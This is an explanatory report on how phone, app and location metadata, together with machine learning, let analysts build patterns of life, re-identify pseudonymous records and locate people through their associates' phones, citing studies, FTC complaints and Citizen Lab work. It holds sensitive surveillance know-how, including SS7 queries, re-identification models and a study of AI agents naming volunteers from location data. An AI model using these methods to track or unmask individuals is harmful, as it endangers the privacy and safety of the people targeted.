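# How AI changes surveillance and targeting based on personal metadata

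## What metadata is and how analysts build a pattern of life from it

Metadata is data about a communication or a device, such as which number called which, when, for how long and from where. It does not include what anyone said. Phones, apps, mobile networks, Wi-Fi routers and roadside cameras all produce it. A single entry usually reveals little, but several thousand entries about one phone will show where its owner sleeps and works, whom they meet and on which days their routine changes. Analysts call that description a pattern of life. City planners use such data to study traffic, and advertisers use it to choose an audience. Police, intelligence services, armies and criminals use it to find people and sometimes to kill them.

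Much of this predates modern AI. Investigators were already charting who phoned whom, and analysts usually find a person's home in phone data by simple counting. AI could reduce the work needed to analyze each person, making it practical to include more people, such as a target's driver or cousin, whom a short-staffed team would have skipped.

### The records and who holds them

Phone companies hold the oldest kind of metadata. For each call or text they store a call detail record: the two numbers, the time, the duration and often the cell tower that handled it. Their networks also log which tower a phone is using when nobody is talking. These tower records place a phone only within the tower's coverage area. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a robbery case, puts that area at between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles (roughly 0.3 to 10 square kilometers),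 with about 101 location points a day for each phone. The case concerned a much more precise record, Google's Location History, which combined GPS, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell towers to place a phone within 20 meters about every two minutes, or 720 times a day. More than 500 million people had switched it on. In July 2025 Google moved these histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer search them for the police.

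Most of the location data on sale comes from ordinary apps. The advertising ID, a resettable code that apps and advertisers use to recognize the same phone, links this data together. A weather app, for example, probably includes other companies' code, known as a software development kit or SDK, to show ads or count users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, pointed out in August 2026 that phones have no separate location permission for these kits, so when a user lets the app see their location, the kits can see it too. EFF staff read the public documentation of dozens of widely used advertising kits and highlighted four that share location by default once the app has permission, which the developer may not know.

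From there the data can go straight to a data broker, a company that collects or buys personal data and resells it, or it can go through an auction. In the fraction of a second before an ad appears, the app sends a "bid request" to an ad exchange, which passes it to firms that might want the slot. The request carries the advertising ID, the time, the app's name, the make of the phone and, if location sharing is on, the coordinates. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reports that dozens or hundreds of firms receive each request, and that this happens to an average European a few hundred times a day. Firms that lose the auction see the request too. *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*, a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission, alleges that the broker Mobilewalla took about 60% of its consumer data from such exchanges between January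 2018 and June 2020, and that it kept data from auctions it had lost, against the exchanges' rules. The complaint cites experts' warnings that few technical controls, if any, prevent this.

Location data can be less accurate than its advertised precision suggests. The FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc* quotes another broker's requirement that coordinates have at least five decimal places. The FTC reads this as about one meter, enough to tell which room a person is in. But decimal places only show how finely a coordinate is recorded. A smartphone's location is typically accurate to within about 4.9 meters in the best conditions, according to *Enhancing Interactive Voting-Based Map Matching* (2025), and accuracy gets worse indoors.

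How often a device's location is recorded varies even more. Gravy Analytics claimed to collect over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices, an average of some 17 each, but the signals are spread very unevenly. *Complete Trip* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a year of purchased app data for six Utah counties, with 6.4 billion points from 14.8 million devices in an area of about 2.6 million residents. In 65% of device-months (one device in one calendar month), the device appeared on only one day. Fewer than a tenth of the devices seen in an average month were regularly active, meaning they had at least seven days with at least ten points each, and these typically gave 60 points on an active day. A buyer of such data therefore gets detailed records for a small minority of phones and very little about most of them.

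Commercial location data can be very detailed for some people. In a trial described by Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, Babel Street's tracking tool Locate X returned nearly 100,000 location points over several months for one New Jersey police officer's phone. Only one app on the phone, a department store's, was using its location. The privacy firm behind the trial estimated that the datasets it had bought would let it locate roughly 80% of Android phones but only about 25% of Apple's, which have required apps to ask permission before tracking users since 2021.

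Phone networks can also reveal where a phone is now, because of how roaming works. When a traveler lands abroad, the home operator has to learn which foreign network is serving the phone in order to deliver calls, so operators send one another signaling messages. Older networks use a system called SS7 for this, which was built for a small group of operators who trusted each other. Citizen Lab's *Bad Connection* explains that SS7 cannot verify who sent a message. Diameter, its 4G successor, has protections that operators have largely failed to turn on. Operators also lease network addresses to outside firms, which lets a surveillance company send location queries under an operator's name. The reply usually identifies the cell serving the phone, but some message types return GPS coordinates.

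Citizen Lab's *Finding You* (2023) includes data on queries that three Saudi operators sent about their own subscribers in the United States. On one day in November 2019, they queried each phone roughly every 11 minutes. The American network's firewall would normally block such queries from abroad, but these came from the phones' home operators. Each SS7 query returns only a phone's current position, so this method produces a location history only for phones that someone chose to query repeatedly.

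A Wi-Fi router or Bluetooth beacon reaches a few tens of meters, so a phone that detects one must be close. Apps and the software kits inside them collect these detections, which end up with the same brokers. Webloc, a tracking system that the US company Penlink sells to governments, recorded the names of Wi-Fi networks alongside GPS points. According to its sales documents, a network's name can reveal a surname or a workplace.

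Cameras that read number plates record each passing car's plate, the time and the camera's exact position, but not the car's route between cameras. Police forces, toll operators, parking companies and private camera firms hold these records. Ordinary street video becomes metadata only after software extracts a face, a plate or a vehicle type from it.

### From records to a routine

Tomas, an invented example, drives for the director of a shipping company. Three sets of records track his movements: the phone company's log under his number, location points from apps under an advertising ID, and camera sightings under the car's plate. An analyst can easily sort each set by its identifier, but joining the sets requires data that links the identifiers. Such data is sometimes for sale. The FTC alleges that Mobilewalla bought plain phone numbers already matched to advertising IDs, and other brokers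 offer names and street addresses. Without purchased links, an analyst can compare movements. If an unnamed advertising ID and Tomas's phone number keep appearing in the same districts at the same hours for weeks, and never in two places at once, they probably belong to the same phone.

Analysts next infer the person's home and workplace. *Awakening City* (2022), a study of phone-network records, uses a rule close to the standard one. Home is the cell where a SIM card appears most often between 22:00 and 06:00 on workdays and all day on holidays, and work is the most frequent cell between 09:00 and 16:00 on workdays. The same method works on app data, which gives more precise locations. Venntel, the Gravy Analytics subsidiary that sold to government customers, told them that 90 days of tracking one device had revealed its user's "bed down location" and workplace. The night rule works for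 Tomas, but the day rule does badly because he spends his days in a car, and his most frequent daytime cell may be one that covers a ring road.

He is not unusual. *Exploring the Mobility of Mobile Phone Users* (2012) sorted weekly calling patterns with k-means, a method that divides data into a chosen number of similar groups, and found exactly one home and one office for only about 12% of users. One difficulty is that a call log shows when people use their phones, which is a poor guide to when they are at a place. To address this, *Profiling presence patterns and segmenting user locations from cell phone data* (2018) estimated how likely each person was to be at each place at each hour, then classified places by those hourly patterns. On data with known labels, the method improved on the common rules by 79% for homes and 34% for workplaces. These figures are gains over a weak baseline,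 not accuracy rates.

The phone log also gives Tomas's contact network. The people he calls are one hop away, and the people they call are two. If everyone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, two hops would include about 2,500 people, so analysts weigh each link by how often, how long and at what hour the two numbers connect. These patterns help separate a weekly Sunday evening call to his sister from a number that rings for under a minute at ten past six on workdays, which looks like an employer about to leave the house. App location data contain no calls, so analysts have to infer ties from co-location, which means two devices being in the same place at about the same time.

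The main problem with co-location is that phones can be near each other by chance, so two phones in one train carriage are not evidence that their owners are connected. But if two phones leave the same street before seven, stop at the same office and the same restaurant across town, and come back after ten, several times a month, their owners almost certainly travel together. Webloc can find such links from the places that devices have visited. Tomas's phone travels with the director's on workdays and with his wife's at weekends. Tower records alone would match his phone with thousands of others in the same few square miles.

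Once analysts know Tomas's routine, they can look for departures from it, such as working on a Sunday or driving to an airfield he has never visited. Webloc's documents describe alerts for a watched device that appears somewhere new and for a new device that enters a watched area. A gap in the record is weaker evidence. *Mobile Phone Application Data for Activity Plan Generation* (2024), which used Swedish app data, notes that the location points come from moments when people were using certain apps, so a day without data may mean only that Tomas didn't use those apps. Webloc's data also arrived four to 24 hours late, according to its documents. With that delay, a pattern of life is mostly useful for predicting where Tomas will probably be at a given time, such as seven tomorrow, and analysts need a faster source to confirm that he is there.

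### Identifying, locating, judging

Tomas's case mixes tasks that are easy to confuse, though the evidence on them differs greatly. Identification means working out whose record it is. In the *Chatrie* case, Google first gave detectives location data, without names, for every phone within 150 meters of a robbed credit union. The detectives narrowed the list, and Google then named three users. Location means finding where a known person is, which is all an SS7 query does.

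Judgment means deciding what kind of person someone is, such as a smuggler, a militant or a likely voter. An identification can usually be checked, and a location can be confirmed by going there, but judgments often have no answer that everybody would accept, and the reasoning behind them can be thin. A Mobilewalla employee, explaining how the company estimated the race of protesters from their places of worship, wrote that Hindu temples indicate "you are highly likely to be Hindu/Indian", but a caterer working at a temple could be classified the same way. Tomas presents the same difficulty because he goes wherever the director goes, so software that classifies people by their movements has little basis for distinguishing the two. A system's success at naming the owner of a phone is therefore poor evidence that it can determine whether the owner is dangerous.

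### Where machine learning replaces labor

Analysts can sort records by identifier, count night-time cells and list contacts with ordinary database queries, without AI. Machine-learning models help when the records are incomplete. Li and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to infer whether a trip was by car, bus or rail, or on foot or by bicycle. They then rebuilt the route between scattered points with a hidden Markov model, which finds the most likely sequence of steps behind incomplete observations. Models can also match records that share no identifier, distinguish real companions from people who happen to be nearby, and learn what is unusual for one individual, which an analyst could otherwise do for only a handful of people. With street cameras, software also produces the metadata from the footage.

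Large language models can also read call tables, notes and posts, suggest what they mean, and draft the profile. Penlink now markets CoAnalyst, an investigation product that uses generative AI, but the marketing isn't evidence of how well the product works.

### Four numbers for errors

Claims about such systems are easy to misread without a few definitions. In a hypothetical city of a million phones, 100 belong to couriers for a smuggling ring. The base rate, the share of the population searched that analysts are looking for, is 0.01%. A program flags 90 of the 100 couriers, so its recall, the share of true cases that it finds, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of everyone else that it flags, is 1%, or 9,999 people.

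The program has now flagged 10,089 phones, of which 90 belong to couriers. Its precision, the share of flagged phones that were flagged correctly, is about 0.9%, so more than 99 in every 100 people on the list have nothing to do with smuggling. The program still classified 99% of all phones correctly, so a seller could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate.

In general, with recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

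precision = *r·b* / (*r·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*)).

If other evidence had already narrowed the search to 1,000 phones that included all 100 couriers, the same program would flag 90 couriers and nine others, a precision of about 91%. Only the group of phones searched has changed. A recall figure or a false positive rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many innocent people end up on a list.

### What each kind of evidence misses

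Studies of real datasets observe actual behavior, but only that of the people the data cover. Li and colleagues note that app data generally underrepresent older adults, children and low-income households. *One country, multiple portraits* (2026) found that the gaps differ between data sources and between regions of the same country. *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference* (2024) found that the quality of a person's record in Boston varies with demographic group. Cleaning reduces coverage further. The released Utah dataset keeps 282,508 of the original 14.8 million devices, under 2%, so a success rate measured on cleaned records like these would be weak evidence about the rest.

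Researchers in a controlled experiment have the advantage of knowing the right answer. Unlike a real searcher, they also know that the target is in the data.

Reported cases lean toward successes, and the officials who describe them may want to boast or to protect a method. Tracking through advertising data is especially hard to confirm because it leaves no trace on the phone, as a technologist explained in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, by the Committee to Protect Journalists. Joseph Cox, a reporter who has covered the trade for years, said there that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning. Citizen Lab grants that much of the data is inaccurate but argues that this hardly matters for targeted surveillance, so long as the data includes the target's device. That is a fair point about errors in other people's records, but wrong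 locations under the target's own ID would still send someone to the wrong address.

Contracts, audits and other official records show that an agency paid for a tool and what the seller promised, but they rarely record how often the tool was right. Secrecy hides much more. For example, 39 British police departments would neither confirm nor deny to Citizen Lab that they held information on Webloc. The FTC's complaints are allegations, though they rely heavily on the companies' own emails and sales material.

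Testers check defenses against the attacks they have thought of, usually on one source of data at a time. A phone with its advertising ID switched off, for example, still connects to cell towers, and its owner's car still has a number plate.

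## Identifying people in pseudonymous phone and location records

Before a phone company or data broker shares its records, it usually replaces each name or number with a code. Each person keeps the same code across all their records, so anyone who receives this pseudonymous data can follow someone's calls or movements for months without knowing who they are. Finding out who they are is called re-identification. To measure how hard it is, researchers take real records, hide the identities and count how often they can find a particular person again.

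### Four points in time and place

The best-known test is *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analyzed fifteen months of records from 1.5 million phone users. The records gave each person's location only by hour and nearest antenna, but four such points were enough to single out 95% of the users.

Researchers call this measure unicity. They draw a few random points from one person's record and count how many records in the dataset contain all of them. If only one does, that person is unique, and unicity is the share of people who are unique. Thousands of phones might be near the port at eight on Monday morning, when Tomas, the invented driver, drops off the director. Far fewer of them are also in the restaurant district at nine on Wednesday evening, and after two more points his is probably the only one left. Making records coarser reduces unicity only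 slowly. De Montjoye and colleagues found that it falls with roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so making records ten times coarser would cut it by only about a fifth.

The share can be lower than 95%. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a 2015 analysis of phone records from Shenzhen, found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that adding more points never raised the share much above 80%. Only 37% of the city's mobile users were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States, and a phone that makes few calls leaves few points to match.

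Some researchers argued that figures like these reflected small datasets, since more people would share the same four points in a larger one. One of them, El Emam, estimated that unicity would drop to about 1% in a dataset of around 20 million people. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records from a million people, and four points still singled out 98%. They also tested El Emam's method where they knew the answer. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the real figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has identical records to exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

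The researchers had no data covering a whole country, so they simulated a population of 60 million using real distributions of calling times, popular places and activity. Four known points were enough to single out 93% of the simulated people. They also proved that this share falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows, so extending a straight line from the measured figures gives a lower bound, which is 22% with four points and 87% with five. Nobody has measured the true share in a dataset that large.

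### From a unique record to a name

Unicity shows how many points a searcher would need, but the searcher still has to get them, for example from a geotagged post or by seeing the person make a call. In the tests, the points come from the person's own record, so they always match, but a real searcher's points might not. If Tomas didn't use his phone at the restaurant, the call log has no entry for that evening, and a searcher who required an exact match would reject the right record.

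A unique record does not by itself reveal its owner's name. One way to find the name is to compare the record with others whose owners are known. In *There goes Wally* (2018), Pyrgelis, Kourtellis and colleagues took locations that people reveal under a pseudonym or fake identity and searched for their owners in the phone traces of tens of millions of users across a country. A phone company knows its customers' names, so it can identify the person from a match.

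Location records can also identify a person by revealing their address. In *Please Forget Where I Was Last Summer*, Drakonakis, Ilia and colleagues (2019) used the coordinates attached to public tweets to find the homes of 92.5% of 2,047 Twitter users and the workplaces of 55.6%, down to the postal address. Turning addresses into names used to be the harder step. Krumm (2007) inferred the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data, but could name only about 5% of the drivers using an online phone directory.

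Language models can already identify some people from their writing. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether a team of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do the same from location data. Forty-three volunteers in Switzerland gave their home and work addresses, and the researchers simulated three weeks of location data around those addresses, with gaps and errors modeled on a real broker's dataset. The agents worked out each person's likely home and workplace, then searched public registers and websites for people connected with both. They stopped when the evidence was too weak, for instance when the home was in a large apartment block.

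The agents named 19 of the 43 people and got 18 right (94.7% precision). On average, they took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 per person. The researchers had judged from their own web searches that 25 of the 43 could be named, so the agents correctly named 72% of those and 42% of the whole group.

Much more information about people is online than in 2007, which probably explains part of the improvement on Krumm's 5%. Of the 43 volunteers, 33 appeared by name on a company website and 32 had a LinkedIn profile. The simulated data was also cleaner than real location records, with a clear cluster of points at home and another at work for those who had a workplace. Tomas, who spends his days in a car, would be harder to identify. With only 19 names, the true precision could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

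Call records can also lead to names, even without locations. The Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell collected phone logs from volunteers in a project called MetaPhone. They ran 30,000 of the numbers through Yelp, Google Places and Facebook and matched more than 9,500, as Inverse reported. Adding hand searches raised the share of numbers they could identify to 82%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016). Agents like those in the Swiss study now do this kind of searching for a couple of dollars. Yelp and Google Places list businesses, so many of the automatic matches were probably shops and clinics rather than private people, but calls to a clinic can be more revealing than calls to a friend. The team inferred medical conditions and gun ownership among its 546 participants from the places they had phoned, according to the project's post on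 Web Policy (2014). In a passage reproduced by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers call their dataset small and unrepresentative.

### Recognizing people by how they call

Matching a few known points works only if the searcher's information comes from the same period as the records. Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, asked whether people's calling habits are steady enough for one week of records to identify someone in data from another time.

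One study used 35 weeks of call and text records from 43,606 subscribers of one mobile carrier, with codes in place of the phone numbers. In its scenario, an attacker has the first 15 weeks of these pseudonymous records, plus one later week of records about a known target. The codes differ between the two sets, so the attacker can't look for the same contacts in both and has to recognize the target's behavior instead, which takes four steps.

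First, software turns each person's calls and texts from one week into a list of numbers, such as how many contacts they had, the typical time between calls or texts, and the share of their contacts that accounted for 80% of their activity.

Second, a graph neural network, a type of model built for data about connections, combines a person's numbers with a weighted average of their contacts' numbers. It learns during training which contacts to weight more heavily. The output is a new list of numbers that serves as the person's profile for that week. If the attacker has only the target's own calls and texts (one hop), the profile reflects only the target's behavior. If the attacker also has the contacts' calls and texts (two hops), the profile also reflects how each contact behaves.

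The third step is training. The researchers show the model three profiles at a time: *a* and *p* are the same person in different weeks, and *n* is somebody else. They then adjust the model to reduce the triplet loss,

loss = max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *λ*),

where *d* is the distance between two profiles and *λ* is a safety margin. The loss is zero once the stranger is farther away than the person's own other week by at least the margin. With a margin of 0.5, for example, distances of 0.4 to the same person and 0.6 to the stranger give a loss of 0.3, so training would pull the first pair together and push the stranger away.

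Finally, the attacker computes the target's profile from the later week and ranks all 43,606 subscribers by how close their profiles are to it. With records one week apart, the results were:

| Records the attacker has | Target ranked first | Target in top 10 | Target in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own calls and texts (one hop) | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Also those of the target's contacts (two hops) | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |
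| One hop further (three hops) | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

A blind guess would be right once in 43,606 tries, so even 14.7% is a strong result. Adding the contacts' habits raises the rate to 52.4%. The third hop adds little, though it expands the average network from about 17 people to about 122. Creţu and colleagues suspect that their model may handle networks of that size badly, and that a better one could extract more information from them.

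People's habits change slowly enough that after 20 weeks the two-hop model still ranked the right person first 24.3% of the time, and the one-hop model 5.8%. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, a sign that the model had learned people's ordinary weekly routines. Giving the two-hop model 16 weeks of records about the target instead of one raised its accuracy to 66%. The model identified some people week after week, and people with more calls and texts, spread evenly over their contacts, were easier to identify.

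Creţu and colleagues' study also gives the clearest measurement of what newer AI adds. They rebuilt a 2014 method, which used a random forest on hand-designed descriptions of each person's network, and it identified 0.3% of people in their data. Adding their own behavioral measurements raised this to 8.3%. Most of the remaining gap to 52.4% therefore comes from the neural network and how they trained it.

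In the same study, when the task was only to determine whether two profiles belonged to the same person, the model identified 99% of true pairs at a false positive rate of 5%. But at that setting, a search for one person would also flag about 2,180 of the other 43,605 subscribers.

The researchers then tried the method on four weeks of Bluetooth data from 587 students at the Technical University of Denmark. A project there had given first-year students phones that checked every five minutes which of the others were in range. Using only each student's direct encounters, the model ranked the right student first 26.4% of the time and in the top ten 60.1% of the time. Sapiezynski, Stopczynski and colleagues (2019), who released the data in *Interaction data from the Copenhagen Networks Study*, had held back location and Wi-Fi records, partly because Danish home addresses are public by default.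 They also removed the calendar dates, and concluded that re-identification wasn't reasonably likely. Creţu and colleagues didn't name any students, but someone with a neighboring week of a student's Bluetooth encounters would have about a one-in-four chance of picking out that student's record, which also lists their calls, texts and Facebook friendships with other participants.

The strong two-hop result for phone data requires the records of the target's contacts as well as the target's own. A phone company has these records, and an intelligence agency may be able to demand them. An attacker who had only the target's phone would have one hop of data. The method might in principle recognize Tomas on a new number if he kept his habits, but the study didn't include people who had switched phones or were trying to hide.

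### Models that learn how people move

The equivalent task for location records is trajectory-user linking, in which a model receives a day of movements without a name and picks the person who made them from a list of known users. Most of this research uses check-ins, in which people tell an app such as Foursquare which venue they are visiting. Researchers train the model on the earlier part of each person's history and test it on the rest.

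Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Trajectory-User Linking with Dual-Stream Representation Networks*, built a model called ScaleTUL. One part looks for short-term patterns and another for longer ones, and training pulls together the profiles of one person's trips, much as the triplet loss does. They compared it with an earlier neural model, MainTUL, and with nearest-neighbor matching, a simple method that assigns a trajectory to the user with the most similar known ones. These are the shares of trajectories that each method linked to the right user on its first guess:

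| Users to choose from | Nearest-neighbor matching | MainTUL | ScaleTUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 in Tokyo | 44.3% | 60.7% | 65.1% |
| 800 in Tokyo | 37.5% | 57.0% | 60.6% |
| 5,000 across the US | 45.6% | 51.4% | 54.9% |
| 10,000 across the US | 39.0% | 43.9% | 44.9% |

The neural models always outperform simple matching, but ScaleTUL's lead over it shrinks from 23 percentage points among 800 Tokyo users to six among 10,000 Americans, where ScaleTUL is also barely ahead of MainTUL, another neural model. This may be partly due to the data rather than the number of users, since people spread over a whole country share fewer venues than people in one city.

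Newer work still uses small groups. In *Multi-Relational Knowledge Graph Enhanced Embedding for Trajectory-User Linking*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a map of relations between venues, visit times, types of place and travel speeds. In their largest test, with 1,400 users in Jakarta, their model's first-guess accuracy was 10.67% higher than the strongest competitor's.

Simple rules can do well at grouping trips by person when people's routines are distinctive. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of GPS Trip Data to Trajectory-User Linking Attacks*, Ströbl and Kapp (2025) tried to do this with GPS trips that had no codes linking one trip to another. They used no trained model, only assumptions about daily life, such as that most people leave home in the morning and return in the evening. Their rules beat a neural clustering method on almost every measure, but that method was a fairly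 weak baseline because it groups similar routes rather than trips by the same person.

They then supposed that an attacker knew four random points from one person's trips. Among 74 people in Berlin, mostly students, the median score was 0.72 on a scale where 1 means finding all of a person's trips and nobody else's. Among 73 people in Beijing, it was 0.28. For the most exposed quarter of the Berlin group, the attacker would typically recover 18 of a person's 21 trips, plus one wrong trip. In the Beijing data, people who went to places that few others visited tended to be easier to trace, while the number of trips they had recorded made no clear difference.

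A company that withholds its location records may still expose them by sharing a model trained on them. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) audited models that predict where a person will go next, testing whether the models favor real movements from their training data over realistic alternatives. They concluded that such models can memorize and expose people's trajectories, and that privacy audits should be mandatory.

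### When the target may not be in the data

In the identification tests of Creţu and colleagues, the target is always in the dataset, and the model always returns a closest match. A real searcher often doesn't know which company holds the right records. If there were a 50% chance that Tomas was a customer of the carrier whose data they had, the 52.4% identification rate would fall to about 26%, and the other matches would be strangers. Ignoring matches that are too far away would also discard some correct ones. The check-in studies have the same limitation, since the right user is always on the list. The Swiss experiment is closer to real conditions because the agents could decline to answer. Eighteen of its 43 volunteers couldn't be narrowed down to a single name, and the agents wrongly named one of those 18.

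The tests also covered far fewer people than live in a country. Creţu and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slowly as they added people, but they could test no more than 43,606. ScaleTUL's accuracy fell ten percentage points when the number of users doubled from 5,000 to 10,000, which is not enough to predict how it would perform with ten million. However, a searcher who knows the target's town or employer may need to consider only a few thousand phones, which is within the range tested.

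Researchers also tend to choose people with plenty of data. Zhang and colleagues selected the users with the most trajectories in each place. Most phones in the Utah app data, however, left records too sparse for a model to learn a routine.

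## Locating a person through the records of other people

A person can stop producing records and still appear in other people's. Suppose the director whom Tomas drives left her phone at home and used no apps. Tomas would still carry a phone, as would her assistant and her husband, and the records from each phone would reveal something about where she goes. How much a searcher could learn this way depends on whose records the searcher can get and how closely those people's movements match hers.

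### The odds of having a compromised contact

*Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) models a population as a network of people linked by calls, friendships or meetings. In the model, an attacker controls a few randomly chosen phones or accounts, perhaps through a malicious app, a hack or a court order, and sees whatever they hold about their owners' contacts. The paper calculates how many other people the attacker can observe as a result.

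The one-hop case takes only a few lines. Let *c* be the share of people whose phones the attacker controls, and let *d* be the number of contacts that some other person has. The chance that any one contact is outside the attacker's control is 1 − *c*. If the contacts are independent of one another, the chance that all of them are outside it is 1 − *c* multiplied by itself *d* times. The person stays hidden only in that case, so the chance of becoming visible through at least one contact is about

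1 − (1 − *c*)^*d*.

If an attacker controls 1% of phones and a person has 100 contacts, the chance that the attacker controls at least one contact's phone is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the attacker controls 10% of phones and the person has only 20 contacts, the chance is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 1% of phones and ten contacts, it is just under 10%. The exact formula differs slightly because an attacker can't control the same phone twice, but the difference is negligible in a large population.

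These percentages are easy to overinterpret. If an attacker controls 1% of phones and a person has 100 contacts, the attacker controls one of those contacts' phones on average, and Radaelli and colleagues proved that the attacker sees on average only about 1% of that person's links. The one contact could be Tomas, or a dentist whom the director sees twice a year.

The formula's estimate was close to the reported figure in one real case. Facebook once let apps collect the profiles of their users' friends, and about 270,000 people installed one that passed this data to the British company Cambridge Analytica. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the same work, used the number of installs and the distribution of friend counts to calculate that the app should have reached 68.0 million US profiles. Facebook's own figure was 70.6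 million. The paper also calculated that a user with 100 friends had a 12% chance of having their data collected this way, and a user with 500 friends had a 48% chance. This is only one case, and the friend counts came from 2011, three years before the app collected the data.

Very popular users were not the main reason the app reached so many profiles. When Houssiau and colleagues recalculated its reach with a limit of 1,000 friends per user, which would have affected about 3% of users, the share of profiles exposed fell only from 32.9% to 32.6%. With a limit of 250, which would have affected almost half of users, the app would still have reached 24%.

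### Two hops out

Investigators who obtain someone's phone records can often obtain the records of that person's contacts too. US intelligence agencies could once collect records up to three hops from a suspect, where a contact is one hop away and a contact's contact is two. In 2015 the limit fell to two hops. To see what such rules allow, Radaelli and colleagues studied 1.4 million customers of one phone company and linked any two who had called or texted each other over four weeks.

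With one hop, an attacker who controls 1% of phones sees about 2% of these links, because controlling the phone at either end is enough. If the attacker also gets the records of those phones' contacts, the share rises to 46% over the month, or 32% with a single week of data. Adding one more hop, the records of the contacts' contacts, raises it to 98% over the month.

Some numbers, such as a taxi firm's, are hubs that connect to thousands of others. Even a small random sample of phones will probably include someone who has called a hub, and the attacker then sees all of that number's links as well. But people's contacts also tend to know each other, and this clustering limits what the attacker sees because the second hop often leads back to people already visible. Radaelli and colleagues found both hubs and clustering in the phone data. On simulated networks with the same number of people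 and links, the attacker saw more when the network had hubs and little clustering, and less when it was highly clustered and had no hubs.

The 46% figure counts pairs of people, so two people who talk every day count the same as two who exchanged one text. It also covers only calls and texts between customers of the same company. The attacker would see a smaller share, 36% on average, of the links of a person whose own phone was not compromised.

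Using the same kind of data, Houssiau and colleagues found that an agency monitoring 0.01% of phones, about 140 in this network, could see 18.6% of all links under the two-hop rule. They read that rule as letting the agency collect the full records of contacts' contacts. This reaches one layer of links further than the 2018 calculation, so the two results aren't comparable. For comparison with real surveillance, they cite a French judicial agency that has more than 10,000 numbers under surveillance at any time, equal to about 0.015% of the French population.

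However, police don't choose numbers at random. People under investigation often know one another, so their contacts overlap more than strangers' contacts do, and the same number of phones would probably expose fewer links than the model predicts. Being within two hops of a suspect is also very weak evidence about anyone, since so many people are.

### Phones that detect other phones

A phone can also reveal nearby people its owner doesn't know, because phones detect one another's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi signals. An app on one person's phone could therefore record where it came within range of somebody else's phone.

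Radaelli and colleagues used the Copenhagen students' Bluetooth data to estimate the chance, for each hour and square kilometer, that a phone would come within range of at least one phone the attacker controlled. The chance rose quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly as 0.13 ln(*m*) − 0.05, where *m* is the number of controlled phones per square kilometer. With 200 controlled phones per square kilometer, it was above 60%.

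They then applied this curve to census data and estimated that an attacker with an app on 1% of London's phones could locate about 56% of the other residents in a given hour. In the 2023 version, the figure for the whole population is 57%, or 86% if 10% of people install the app. Utah has 15 people per square kilometer, compared with London's 4,500, and the corresponding figures there are 9% and 38%.

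The London number is an extrapolation from students at one technical university, who sit in the same lecture halls for hours. Two phones in the same square kilometer of campus are probably more likely to come within range of each other than two in the same square kilometer of a residential district, which would make 56% too high. Radaelli and colleagues argue that the estimate is conservative because Wi-Fi reaches further than Bluetooth. But newer phones keep changing the identifiers they broadcast, so an observer who detects the same phone twice can't always tell that it is the same one.

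### When the attacker chooses whom to watch

The model assumes that every phone is equally likely to be compromised. That fits malicious apps and phishing, where the attacker compromises the phone of anyone who falls for them. Radaelli and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation and didn't study attackers who choose which phones to compromise.

The formula is easy to adapt. If *p*₁ is the chance of compromising the first contact, *p*₂ the chance for the second, and so on, the chance of compromising at least one is

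1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

In a hypothetical city of a million people, an attacker with ten random phones has a 0.1% chance of controlling the phone of at least one of the director's 100 contacts. An attacker who targets the ten people closest to her, with a 20% chance of success on each, has an 89% chance of controlling at least one of their phones, whatever the size of the city. These phones also reveal much more about her location, because the people closest to her are with her more often. Israel reportedly used this approach when it tracked Iranian leaders through their guards.

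A large staff therefore makes it harder to stay hidden, since each driver, guard or assistant gives the attacker another chance. The calculation assumes that these chances are independent, which they often aren't. If all the guards leave their phones at the gate under the same rule, the attacker's attempts fail together, and the true chance of success is well below 89%. If they all use the same messaging app and it has a flaw, one success may lead to the rest.

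An attacker who gets Tomas's phone still has to work out whether the director is near it. On a workday morning she probably is, but at lunchtime he may be refueling the car while she is in a meeting. Locating a second associate's phone makes the inference more reliable. If Tomas's and her assistant's phones are both outside the same restaurant, the director is probably inside, although they could be having lunch without her.

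### Predicting someone's movements from other people's

Many associates go to some of the same places as the target, even though they don't travel together. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (Chen, Kelty and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the past movements of a person's friends, and even of strangers, help predict where that person will go next.

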